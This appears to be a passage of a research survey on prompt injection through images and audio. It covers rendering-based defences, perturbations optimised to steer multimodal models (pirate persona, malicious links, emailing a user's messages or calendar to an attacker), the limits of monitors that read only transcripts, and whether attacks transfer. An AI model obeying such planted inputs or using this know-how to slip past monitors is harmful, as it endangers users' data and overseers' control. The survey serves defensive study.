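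PromptArmor used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in the tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, so a current model might recognise more of these commands. All five detectors combined wrongly flagged only 2.5 per cent of harmless comments and issue reports. But a page in that set had 6.7 such passages on average, so if the errors were independent, about 15.5 per cent of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm.

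An operator might also remove any suspicious passages from the transcript and then give it to the model. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that this did not stop every attack. The model still had the unfiltered image.

### Detection rates for speech

When speech is clear, a transcript keeps most of the information a content filter uses. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, transcribed recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and trained a small language model to label the transcripts safe or unsafe. It labelled 85 to 100 per cent of the recordings correctly, depending on the test set. Training it on text with realistic transcription errors raised its average accuracy on two of the six sets from 92 to 95 per cent. When trained only on English, it did worse in 16 other languages, with F1 scores (which fall with both missed cases and false alarms) between 0.56 and 0.69,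 compared with 0.86 in English.

These tests measure whether a classifier can recognise harmful content such as fraud or threats, but a planted command may contain none. "Forward the last email to this address" is an ordinary sentence. To flag it, a monitor needs evidence that the user didn't say it, and a plain transcript doesn't record who was speaking.

Some sounds, such as a gunshot or a scream, contain no words to transcribe. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) played harmless speech over recordings of violent or sexual scenes. A transcript would contain only the harmless speech. Even with the full audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify the harm in 89 per cent of these clips.

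Speech recognition has more trouble with overlapping voices and may transcribe only the louder speaker. Yang and colleagues also mixed harmful sentences with harmless ones. When asked to describe the clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported what both voices said or declined for safety reasons in 93 per cent of cases. But when asked whether a clip was suitable for a particular listener, such as a five-year-old, it missed the harm in 37 per cent. A guard model trained on such mixtures missed 13 per cent. Most of Gemini's failures therefore came from misjudging words it could make out.

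In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played commands over a user's speech to 11 models that could call simulated tools. On average, the models followed the planted command in 49 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69 per cent. Some of the commands were inaudible or hard to understand for people, so a human listener would be a poor monitor here.

Their defence uses information that a plain transcript lacks. It splits the recording into two tracks, compares the voices, and transcribes the secondary track. If that track has a different speaker and contains a meaningful sentence, the defence blocks it. It detected more than 80 per cent of several types of attack. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5 per cent in a station, a street, a bus and a park, but 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting room, where other people were talking.

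### Converting text to images as a defence

Even with a perfect transcript, a monitor can't tell whether the model will act on the words. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six models pairs of incompatible instructions, one typed and one written in an image, such as writing a sentence about a cat and writing one about a dog. Given either instruction alone, the models nearly always obeyed it. Given both, they followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image, depending on the model.

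The researchers used this preference to defend against prompt injection. Before the model receives a web page, email or other untrusted text, their software converts it to a plain black-on-white image and leaves the user's request as text. The model can still use the facts in the image but is less likely to follow any commands there. The operator keeps the original text, so a monitor can check it without OCR.

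Across ten models, the conversion never increased the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. For commands planted in a user's document, the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75 per cent to zero. In a test of agents using tools over several steps, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83 to 42 per cent. Converting the text to speech also reduced attack success on two audio models, from 27 to 1 per cent on one and from 51 to 16 per cent on the other.

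According to Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, models follow typed instructions more readily than instructions in images because developers train them to follow instructions mainly with text. To test this, they trained three models on harmless instructions written in images, and attacks in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Models may therefore become more vulnerable to such attacks as developers train more of them to operate computers from screenshots.

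Against stronger attacks, the conversion helped some models much more than others. The researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts, and counted a case as a failure if any attack worked. On banking tasks, the conversion reduced failures from 98 to 10 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83 to 31 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also lowered success in software repair, where one misread character can ruin an edit, by 9 or 10 points in two of the three models tested. It offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as an uploaded photograph.

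### The same commands as text and as page images

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines which commands still work when documents are converted from text to images. The researchers planted a command in each of 191 English documents that came with questions. They gave every model each document both as text and as page images, keeping the question and the wording of the command the same. They also used a system prompt to instruct the models to treat the document as untrusted.

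One kind of command told the model to append a marker to its answer, another to put the marker and the answer on one line in a set format, and the third to replace the answer with the phrase "You are attacked!"

| Model | Append: text → image (%) | Format: text → image (%) | Replace: text → image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
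| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 → 4.5 | 61.6 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 0.0 |

Models followed commands less often in every case when the commands were shown as page images, but the size of the drop varied. Qwen almost stopped appending markers but still replaced its answer in 78 per cent of trials, so a test that used only the append command would have made it look safe. Gemini almost never replaced its answer but still followed about half of the other commands. GPT-5-nano followed most of the append and format commands as text but none of them as images.

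A general failure to read the pages does not explain the drop. Qwen answered the original question perfectly from both the text and the image on 46 documents, and on these it followed the append command in 72 per cent of the text versions and 3 per cent of the images.

The result also depended on how the researchers drew the page and how many attempts an attacker had. Larger type and higher resolution each raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replacement command by more than 25 points. Lower resolution protected Qwen better but made its ordinary answers worse. In a separate test with commands on their own page, the researchers allowed up to eight differently worded attempts per document. For Qwen, the gap between text and images shrank from 37 points to 3 on the append command and disappeared on the format command. Gemini showed the same pattern on these two commands, consistent with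 its poor result under the pooled attacks of Zhang, Baroian and colleagues. GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images.

The loss of usefulness was small on the documents' original questions, where every model's score with images was within 7 per cent of its score with text. But on extra questions that required two pieces of evidence, Qwen's score fell by 38 per cent, while other models lost much less or nothing. The conversion is therefore worth testing as one layer of defence, on the specific model and with repeated attacks, but a single average success rate is a poor measure of the protection it gives.

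### Reading a command without obeying it

A model might fail to obey a command in an image because it can't read the text, or because it reads the text but carries on with the user's request. To distinguish these causes, Liu, Xu and colleagues asked three models to copy out the planted passage in 90 of the documents, then to identify what it requested. They compared the results with how often each model obeyed the passage while answering the original question.

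The models often failed to obey commands in page images even when they could read them. Gemini copied 91 per cent of the append commands and correctly identified 91 per cent, but obeyed only 38 per cent. It copied 96 per cent of the replacement commands and obeyed none. GPT-5-nano copied about half of the append and format commands and obeyed none. In the main task, Qwen obeyed none of the append commands that it successfully copied from images.

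Permission from the user also changed the models' behaviour. Once the user allowed Gemini to follow instructions in the document, it carried out every append and format command, though the page was unchanged. Gemini evidently had the information it needed from the image before then, but did not treat the commands as having much authority.

Qwen obeyed the append and format commands far more often when the researchers ran OCR on the page images and gave it the transcripts instead. It obeyed them in 42 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 1 per cent of the page images and 71 per cent of the original texts. OCR errors may explain some of the gap between the transcripts and the originals, although correcting the errors within the command made little clear difference to how often Qwen obeyed.

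A monitor that flags every visible command will therefore raise many alarms about commands the model would have ignored. If it had recognised the same append commands that Gemini identified, it would have raised more than two alarms for each command Gemini obeyed. Some of those alarms would still be useful, because a planted command shows that someone tried an attack. But images also contain many legitimate commands, such as "Sign here" on a form or "Click to continue" on a web page. To tell planted commands from legitimate ones, a monitor needs the user's request and the source of the image as well as the transcript.

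Ignoring visible commands on the grounds that models rarely obey them would be worse, given Qwen's 78 per cent compliance rate and the effect of repeated attempts. Testing whether the model obeys the transcript would not reliably show whether it obeys the page either, since Qwen treated the two so differently. For the same reason, an operator who makes a transcript for the monitor should not add it to the model's own input without good reason.

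The choice of transcriber also matters, because a general-purpose model is risky if the text it is copying can redirect it. When the researchers gave Qwen the text version of a document and asked it to copy out the replacement command, it obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases. It did better with page images, copying the command correctly in 76 per cent of cases.

Finding the words on the page does not show where the command is inside the model. In a further experiment on 48 documents, Liu, Xu and colleagues stopped Qwen from using the positions that held the command. Obedience to the append command fell from 91 per cent to zero for text, but only from 53 to 47 per cent for images. The image encoder had spread the command to visual tokens elsewhere on the page. Obedience stopped only when the researchers blocked the whole page, or blocked the command's positions and replaced the other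 tokens with ones from a clean page. To remove a command found with OCR, a monitor should therefore paint over the words before the image reaches the encoder.

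## Images and sounds optimised to act as instructions

Researchers have altered ordinary photographs and recordings, without adding any words, so that a model answers in Spanish, interprets a falling share price more positively or sends an email that nobody asked for. These inputs contain no written command to paint over and no command for OCR or speech recognition to transcribe, so researchers can use them to test directly whether a continuous input can act as an instruction.

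### How a picture can act as a soft prompt

To make one of these pictures, researchers choose questions that users might ask about it and the answers they want the model to give. A program then searches for a small change to the picture that makes those answers likely. If x is the picture, δ is the change, and each question qᵢ has a wanted answer aᵢ, the search looks for the δ that maximises

Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | qᵢ, x + δ)

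while δ stays below a set size. The result is an optimised perturbation. The search normally needs the model's weights, which it uses to work out how each pixel affects the probability of the answers.

The search resembles training a soft prompt, except that the program adjusts pixels, which changes the visual tokens. The language model cannot separate what these tokens describe from their other effects on it, so if the altered tokens influence it as a soft prompt would, its answers change accordingly. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who cannot insert a soft prompt into a stranger's conversation can still post a picture.

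A change that looks small can greatly alter the vectors an image encoder produces. Zhang and colleagues compared altered pictures with the originals on a measure of visual similarity, where identical pictures score 1. The altered pictures averaged about 0.35, close to the 0.38 for ordinary edits such as compression, blurring and flipping, while unrelated pictures scored almost zero. When they compared the vectors from MiniGPT-4's image encoder, the altered pictures averaged 0.58, closer to the 0.54 for unrelated pictures than to the 0.69 for ordinary edits. The scores varied a good deal from picture to picture.

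### Early attacks with fixed replies

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried two simpler methods before this one. They added commands to images as writing and to recordings as speech, but the two open models they used, LLaVA and PandaGPT, did not follow the commands. They also looked for images whose vectors matched the embeddings of a written command, but this failed because the image encoder's vectors and the word embeddings lie too far apart. The perturbations that worked are therefore unlikely to reproduce the embeddings of a written command, and there is little reason to expect nearest-token decoding to recover one.

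Their perturbations instead controlled the model's first reply. One altered picture made LLaVA begin the conversation by saying it would talk like a pirate. Chatbots keep earlier replies in their input, so this statement then acted as an instruction, and LLaVA's later replies followed it. An altered recording made PandaGPT give the user a phishing message. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed only a handful of examples, reported no success rates and did not limit the size of the change. They describe the attack as "not stealthy" because the instruction appears in plain words in the first reply, so a monitor that reads the model's replies would see all of it.

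In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested optimised inputs on requests that had not been used to optimise them. The best images made a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA answer all 1,000 test requests with the same advertisement for a malicious download. The same search over typed tokens, with no image, produced the exact advertisement for 13.5 per cent of requests, although most of the failures contained it followed by stray words. Continuous inputs were much easier to optimise here, but an assistant that gives the same advertisement whatever the user asks would soon attract attention.

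When Bailey and colleagues confined the change to a square patch that could appear anywhere in the picture, recognisable words and objects emerged in some of the patches. OCR might detect some of those words, though the patched pictures were also the most conspicuous of the altered pictures.

In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues tried to use a picture in place of a written prompt telling LLaVA that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome, next to the Colosseum. They recorded the probabilities LLaVA gave to its next words with this prompt, mostly on general requests unrelated to the tower. They then searched for a picture that produced the same probabilities without the prompt. To test the result, they asked 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is. LLaVA answered all 20 as if the tower were in Rome with the written prompt, and 17 with the best picture. When asked which river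 runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber.

Bailey and colleagues set no limit on how much that picture could differ from the original. When they imposed a limit and gradually tightened it, the score fell to 14 of the 20, then 8, then 2, and eventually zero. The fixed advertisement still worked 94 per cent of the time at a limit where the Rome picture had no effect. Making a model reason from a false fact therefore took a much larger change to the picture than making it recite a sentence.

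### Steering answers that still fit the question

Zhang and colleagues tried to make images that would change the character of a model's answer while keeping it a sensible reply to whatever the user asked. They call the hidden aim a meta-instruction. Their study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but the models they tested, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all date from 2023 and were weak by the time of publication. None of them could reliably recognise black words on a white background, so hidden lettering can't explain the results.

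The researchers took 15 photographs from standard collections and had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each. They set twelve objectives: a positive, negative or neutral tone; formal or informal style; English, Spanish or French; a Republican or Democratic slant; a cryptocurrency advertisement; and a link to a malicious site. ChatGPT also wrote answers that met each objective. The search used 40 per cent of the questions for each photograph, and the researchers tested the result on the other 60 per cent. Classifiers and ChatGPT judged whether the answers from these tests met the objective.

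Three of the objectives are weak tests, because the models nearly always answered in formal English anyway, and usually in a neutral tone. For the other nine, each cell below gives the percentage of answers that met the objective with an unaltered picture, with an unaltered picture plus a typed instruction, and with an altered picture and no typed instruction.

| Objective | MiniGPT-4: none / typed / altered | LLaVA: none / typed / altered | InstructBLIP: none / typed / altered |
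|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Republican | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
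| Advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Malicious link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The altered pictures produced a higher rate than the unaltered pictures in 26 of the 27 cases, and a higher rate than the typed instruction in 20. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1 per cent of the time when told to in writing and 21 per cent of the time with the altered picture. But the pictures were unreliable. Only three of the 27 rates were above 50 per cent, all of them for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's answers were negative 25 per cent of the time with a typed instruction, 5 per cent with the altered picture and 3 per cent with the original. The picture meant to make InstructBLIP's answers more negative made them less negative.

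Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some abilities of the language models inside them, and that the perturbations recover these abilities. This is plausible, since Llama 2, the language model inside LLaVA, can write Spanish. But the comparison favours the pictures, because each perturbation came from a search over dozens of worked examples for its own photograph, while the typed instruction was a single sentence that nobody had tuned. InstructBLIP also hardly followed typed instructions at all, giving formal answers only 13 per cent of the time when asked for formality, compared with 94 per cent when given no instruction. The results show that a picture can have effects that one plain sentence doesn't, but a better sentence might have worked as well as the picture.

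Subtler changes usually worked less well. When the researchers halved the largest change allowed to any pixel, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44 to 26 per cent. When they instead limited the total change to the picture, the share ranged from 25 per cent at the tightest limit to 83 per cent at the loosest, which was higher than with the typed instruction. The researchers measured similarity by computation and did not ask people whether they could spot the altered pictures.

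### What a reader of the answers would notice

ChatGPT judged about 96 per cent of the answers relevant to both the picture and the question, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for unaltered pictures. Perturbations from an earlier method, designed to force harmful text, scored zero on the same test because the model's answers did not address the question. The three models still mostly agreed that the picture's original label described it. LLaVA did so for 96 per cent of altered pictures and 100 per cent of the originals.

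This matters for a monitor that reads only the answers, because a reply that ignores the question is one of the easiest signs of tampering to detect. In one of the study's examples, a user shows LLaVA a share price chart and asks how the drop near the end might affect investors' confidence. LLaVA answers that confidence could suffer when it is given the original chart, but presents the drop as a chance to buy at a lower price when given an altered one. In another example, LLaVA describes a row of armed men as probably soldiers, as terrorists or as a liberation army, depending on the version of the photograph. A model that nobody had attacked could give any of these answers, so a reader would need the image or the model's answer to the unaltered version to find fault with them.

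Relevance is a lenient test, because a slanted answer or one in Spanish can pass it. An English-speaking user would notice the Spanish at once, and a filter could find the advertisement and the link, which are in plain text. The concern about undetected changes to the output therefore applies mainly to tone and slant.

Even there, the answers contain some evidence of tampering. The study measured sentiment with a classifier that read only text, and a monitor could run the same classifier. But ordinary answers are sometimes positive too. MiniGPT-4's answers were positive 18 per cent of the time for unaltered pictures and 44 per cent for altered ones, so a positive answer is about 2.4 times as likely when someone has tampered with the picture. If one picture in a thousand were altered, a monitor that flagged every positive answer would be right about once in 400 flags. Many answers about the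 same picture would give stronger evidence. Political slant was a clearer sign of tampering in this test, since none of the models showed any on the unaltered photographs, but in a conversation about politics some answers would be slanted without any tampering.

### An instruction or a bias

A picture that makes a model's positive answers more common might contain something like the instruction "be positive", or it might raise the probability of cheerful words without conveying an instruction. Success rates alone don't distinguish these possibilities.

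Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, used pictures to bias models towards or away from particular behaviours. Steering vectors do this when added to a model's hidden states, and *VISOR* searched for pictures that shifted the hidden states in the same way, without using any sentence as a target. Two models were then given a choice between two responses, and the score was the share of probability they placed on the one that showed the behaviour. For refusing requests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 64 with a plain grey picture, 83 with a picture meant to increase refusal and 42 with one meant to reduce it. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, a picture lowered the score from 69 to 39, while a system prompt against it lowered the score only to 67. Accuracy on 14,000 unrelated exam questions changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. *VISOR* did not test how the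 models behaved when they wrote their own answers. In a follow-up, *VISOR++* (2025), a single picture imitated steering vectors in two models.

The Eiffel Tower picture seems closer to an instruction, because LLaVA drew a conclusion about the river that the training requests had not covered. But the answers to all 20 test questions should change if the tower moved, so a picture that just made LLaVA favour Rome would also have scored well. A stricter test would add questions whose answers should stay the same, such as which city the Louvre is in. If the picture made LLaVA place the Louvre in Rome too, its effect would look more like a bias.

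Bailey and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They made images that caused LLaVA to copy the user's message, whatever it was, into a command to email it to an attacker. The best image worked for every test message, and one altered only to a limited degree worked for 96 per cent. The correct output depended on the message, so a fixed preference for certain words could not have produced it. The model had to apply a rule to new text, much as it would with a written instruction.

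Zhang and colleagues' language results are harder to interpret. A model that has begun a sentence in Spanish tends to finish it in Spanish, so a perturbation that affected only the first word or two could explain them. A researcher could test this by starting each reply with a few English words and checking whether the model switched back to Spanish. The user's prompt could also ask for English, to see which language the model used, or tell the model to follow any instructions in the picture. Such permission made Gemini obey visible commands on a page. If it did not change how a model responded to an altered picture, the model would probably not be treating the picture as a command.

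The distinction is less important to the first premise than it seems, because the email picture and the more effective language pictures all steer the model across many different questions. It matters more for translating these inputs into words. A method that looks for a hidden instruction may find nothing in a picture that only changes how likely different responses are. An accurate description would have to state the picture's effect, such as "this makes refusals less likely".

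### Sounds that control a model's reply

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive audio study, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They altered clips of speech, music and other sounds to attack 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The attacker in their scenario controls a recording that a user plays to the model, but does not know what the user will ask. They tested each altered clip with 100 typed or spoken requests that they had not used when optimising it.

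The attack aimed to make models give fixed replies, such as a claim that the audio is empty, a refusal, a false fact, a phishing link or an announcement that the model will now talk like a pirate. For three models that could use tools, it also aimed to make them search the web, download a file and email the user's calendar to a stranger. Average success across these kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79 to 96 per cent. Voxtral-Mini sent the calendar in only 59 per cent of trials because it frequently asked the user to confirm first. The attack also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral that were closely related to the open models.

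These rates are far higher than those for the steering pictures, but the task is different. The sounds force a short fixed reply, as in the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and the rest of the behaviour follows from that reply. Two of the models sometimes corrected the false fact they had just stated, so in those cases the sound had put a sentence into the output without making the model act on it. A written warning to ignore injected instructions, with examples, lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. The sounds therefore seem to act more like a bias than an instruction, though models often disregard such warnings about typed commands too.

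Three of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested round each short stretch of audio to the nearest entry in a fixed list of audio tokens, so the language model receives only vectors from a table. In SpeechGPT, which has 1,000 of these tokens, the attack's success rate fell to between 15 and 42 per cent. The other two have more than 16,000 each, and the attack worked about as well on them as on the models that don't round the audio. Chen and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its small list, which leaves the search fewer options. A fixed list of tokens alone is therefore little protection if it is large and its entries aren't words. An operator could log the audio tokens of such a model exactly, but a monitor that reads text could not interpret them.

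An altered clip is less effective in a longer recording. A 15-second altered segment in a one-minute recording made the smallest model respond that it couldn't process the audio 97 per cent of the time. In a ten-minute recording, the rate fell to 58 per cent.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes short sounds that silence a speech model or make it do a different task from the one in its typed prompt, with success rates above 95 per cent. Some versions silence the model only for speakers of a chosen gender or language. This resembles a conditional instruction, but it could also arise because different voices interact with the sound differently. A tester who tried such a sound only with speakers outside the chosen group would find nothing unusual.

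### Playback through the air

Most of these experiments give the model an exact digital file. Sound played through a loudspeaker picks up echoes, background noise and distortion from the microphone, any of which could spoil a finely tuned perturbation. Chen and colleagues did not test loudspeaker playback.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made short bursts of noise that caused one model, Qwen2-Audio, to output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". Every burst worked every time when given to the model as a digital file. They then played noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. Success ranged from zero to 100 per cent, depending on whether the search for the noise had allowed for the distortions of playback.

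The 100 per cent figure comes from only ten replies, and the model only wrote the words, since it had no calendar to delete anything from. Changing the recorded noise's sample rate by a fifth, or passing it through an audio compression program, stopped it from working at all. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to allow for these steps too.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested attacks at a greater distance, playing sounds from a smart speaker to a phone two metres away to get past Qwen-Audio's safety training. The attack succeeded in 88, 100 and 70 per cent of cases in three settings that gave the attacker different degrees of control. These tests left out the paper's measures for making the sounds less suspicious to a listener. The attack can therefore work through the air, and some concealment is possible, but these results don't establish that a single sound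 can achieve both.

### What a listener and a transcript register

Chen and colleagues call their sounds imperceptible based on acoustic measurements, without tests on human listeners. Their method makes the perturbation resemble the echo of a room. They compared each altered clip with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the measurements show that the clip resembles an ordinary recording with an echo. Someone who knew the original might still notice the difference, but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

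*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested altered audio on both models and people. The researchers altered a recording of a harmless phrase, "How's the weather today?", so that five models gave harmful answers to it. Five people transcribed 66 altered clips based on two such phrases, without knowing what to expect, and could still identify the harmless phrases. The study did not test whether listeners noticed anything odd about the sound. The researchers used digital files and had full access to each model.

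A faithful transcript of such a clip would contain a question about the weather and no second sentence, unlike the recordings in which Liu and colleagues played commands over a user's speech. But the answer reveals the attack. Llama Guard, a classifier that judges text, labelled 75 per cent of the models' answers unsafe on one set of harmful requests and 81 per cent on another. A monitor that checks both sides of the conversation could also treat a dangerous answer to a harmless question as a warning sign.

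The replies in Chen and colleagues' study vary more in this respect. Some contain a download command or a phishing link, which any text monitor can read. Others, such as "Sorry, I'm unable to help" or a claim that the audio is empty, are not obviously wrong. When the researchers asked the attacked model to compare its reply with the user's request, it detected 28 per cent of the attacks overall, but almost none of those that produced a refusal or a claim that the audio was empty.

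Altered sound can also corrupt the transcript. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played recordings through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them on phones and gave them to a speech recogniser. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the true text) was 7 per cent for ordinary recordings and 78 per cent for altered ones. An incorrect transcript can still read naturally. When Sadasivan and colleagues added noise designed to confuse Qwen2-Audio, the model transcribed "A man on the well" as "Easier said than done."

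## Whether an outsider can make such inputs for an unknown model

Researchers needed LLaVA's weights to optimise the pictures that changed its answers, and an outsider often doesn't have the target model's weights. The second premise, that someone with a motive can get such an input into the model, therefore often depends on transfer, which means that an input built against one model also works on another.

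Anyone can download the weights of an open model. If a company trains an open model further and keeps its version private, an attacker can still study the original. With a closed service such as ChatGPT or Claude, an outsider can usually only send inputs and read the replies.

### The 2024 baseline

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with requests it should refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimised pictures to act as jailbreaks and tested them on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built. They typed harmful requests alongside the pictures, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. A text monitor could have read these requests, so the experiment tests whether the jailbreaks transfer between models, not whether they can be hidden from a monitor.

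Every picture worked on the model the researchers had built it for, but pictures almost never worked on any other model. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference. The researchers also optimised single pictures against eight models at once. Each of these pictures jailbroke all eight models but failed on every model outside the group. Optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one.

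The exceptions were nearly identical models. Four models started from the same components and differed only in whether their training included some extra data. A picture built for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model it was built for. A picture built for a model after one pass through its training data had less effect after three passes, when the model scored about 40 per cent with the picture and about 30 per cent without it.

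For all but one target model, pictures built against eight close relatives of the target worked almost as well as a direct attack. No picture transferred to the remaining model, whose connector the researchers had trained by itself before training it together with the language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable pictures are impossible, and a different search might have found some. They also judged success more strictly than an earlier team that had reported transfer. That team counted any reply without a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues typed one of the team's example requests into the same model with no picture, they got almost the same harmful answer.

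### Changes of tone

Zhang and colleagues had more success with self-interpreting images, which change the character of an answer. They made the images using a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on five other models. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of answers with the intended tone, first for unaltered images and then for altered ones.

| Model tested | Positive: unaltered → altered (%) | Negative: unaltered → altered (%) |
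|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, smaller version | 15 → 32 | 12 → 43 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 26 → 44 | 5 → 35 |
| LLaVA | 13 → 47 | 3 → 12 |
| InstructBLIP | 11 → 31 | 26 → 42 |
| GPT-4o | 28 → 23 | 5 → 6 |

The pictures affected all four open models. A change of tone may be easier to transfer than a jailbreak because it is not something the model would refuse. The researchers tried ten versions of each picture and reported the best one, which inflates the figures. The transferred pictures even did better on LLaVA than the pictures built for LLaVA. If they chose each version by its results on the target model, an attacker would need to query that model to do the same.

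The pictures had no clear effect on GPT-4o, the only closed model in the test. Those meant to make its answers neutral raised the neutral share from 67 to 83 per cent, but any disturbance that made its answers blander would also do this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may preprocess images differently or use a different kind of encoder.

### Closed models that misdescribe pictures

More recent studies report much higher success on closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested altered pictures on five commercial models. The average success rate was 66.7 per cent. Rates ranged from 56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 76 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The researchers built the pictures using only open models, most of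 them image encoders.

Each altered picture still resembles its original to a person, but the attack aims to make models describe a second, unrelated picture. The researchers asked each commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the second picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success. Accidental resemblance can't explain the results, since an older method succeeded only 0.1 per cent of the time on average in the same test on six other commercial models.

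The study therefore shows that an outsider can change what a closed model perceives. A model that describes a photograph of a dog as a bus is still following the user's request for a description. An instruction would change what the model does with the picture, for example by making it describe the dog correctly but in Spanish. It would also have to keep working when the user asked something else. Jia and colleagues gave the models only one request, so their test could not detect such an instruction.

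Misperception can still cause serious harm. An agent might buy the wrong product or approve a forbidden image, and a monitor that relies on a similar model's captions might receive the same false description. But a high rate of misdescription is not evidence that an altered photograph will make a closed model send an email.

Someone might try to get from one to the other by making a model perceive a page with a command written on it. The model would still have to obey the command, and models often ignore commands they can read in page images. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports making closed models produce chosen sentences more often than earlier methods did, partly by adding faint writing to the picture. This is closer to making a model follow an instruction, but OCR might detect the writing, and a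 model can state a sentence without acting on it.

### A jailbreak that does transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) challenges the 2024 baseline more directly. Cui, Li and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B to build one picture, then tested it on five other open models. On one set of harmful requests, the average compliance rate rose from 6 to 52 per cent.

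The attack also adds text to each request, which accounted for most of the effect on LLaVA. LLaVA complied with 21 per cent of the unmodified requests, 91 per cent with the added text alone and 93 per cent with both text and picture. The picture mattered much more for other models. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, complied with less than 1 per cent of requests with the text alone and 36 per cent with both.

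On three closed models, average compliance rose only from 20 to 32 per cent, and the added wording may account for part of that. The models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were all small or old. The published percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the rise for any single model could be due to chance. The picture made refusals less likely but conveyed no request itself. The user typed the harmful request, so a text monitor could read it.

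### Transfer between audio models

The results for sound are also mixed, and most concern transcription errors. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), researchers altered recordings to cause errors in one speech recogniser. The recordings also raised the word error rate of another recogniser of the same type from 2 per cent to as much as 19 per cent, but had almost no effect on Whisper, which has a different design. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes a newer method in which recordings built against a small version of Whisper also disrupted a larger version and recognisers of other designs.

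Attacks do not always transfer between similar models either. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested inaudible changes to audio that ruin the output of noise-removal software. Changes built for one version of a model did not work on two other versions.

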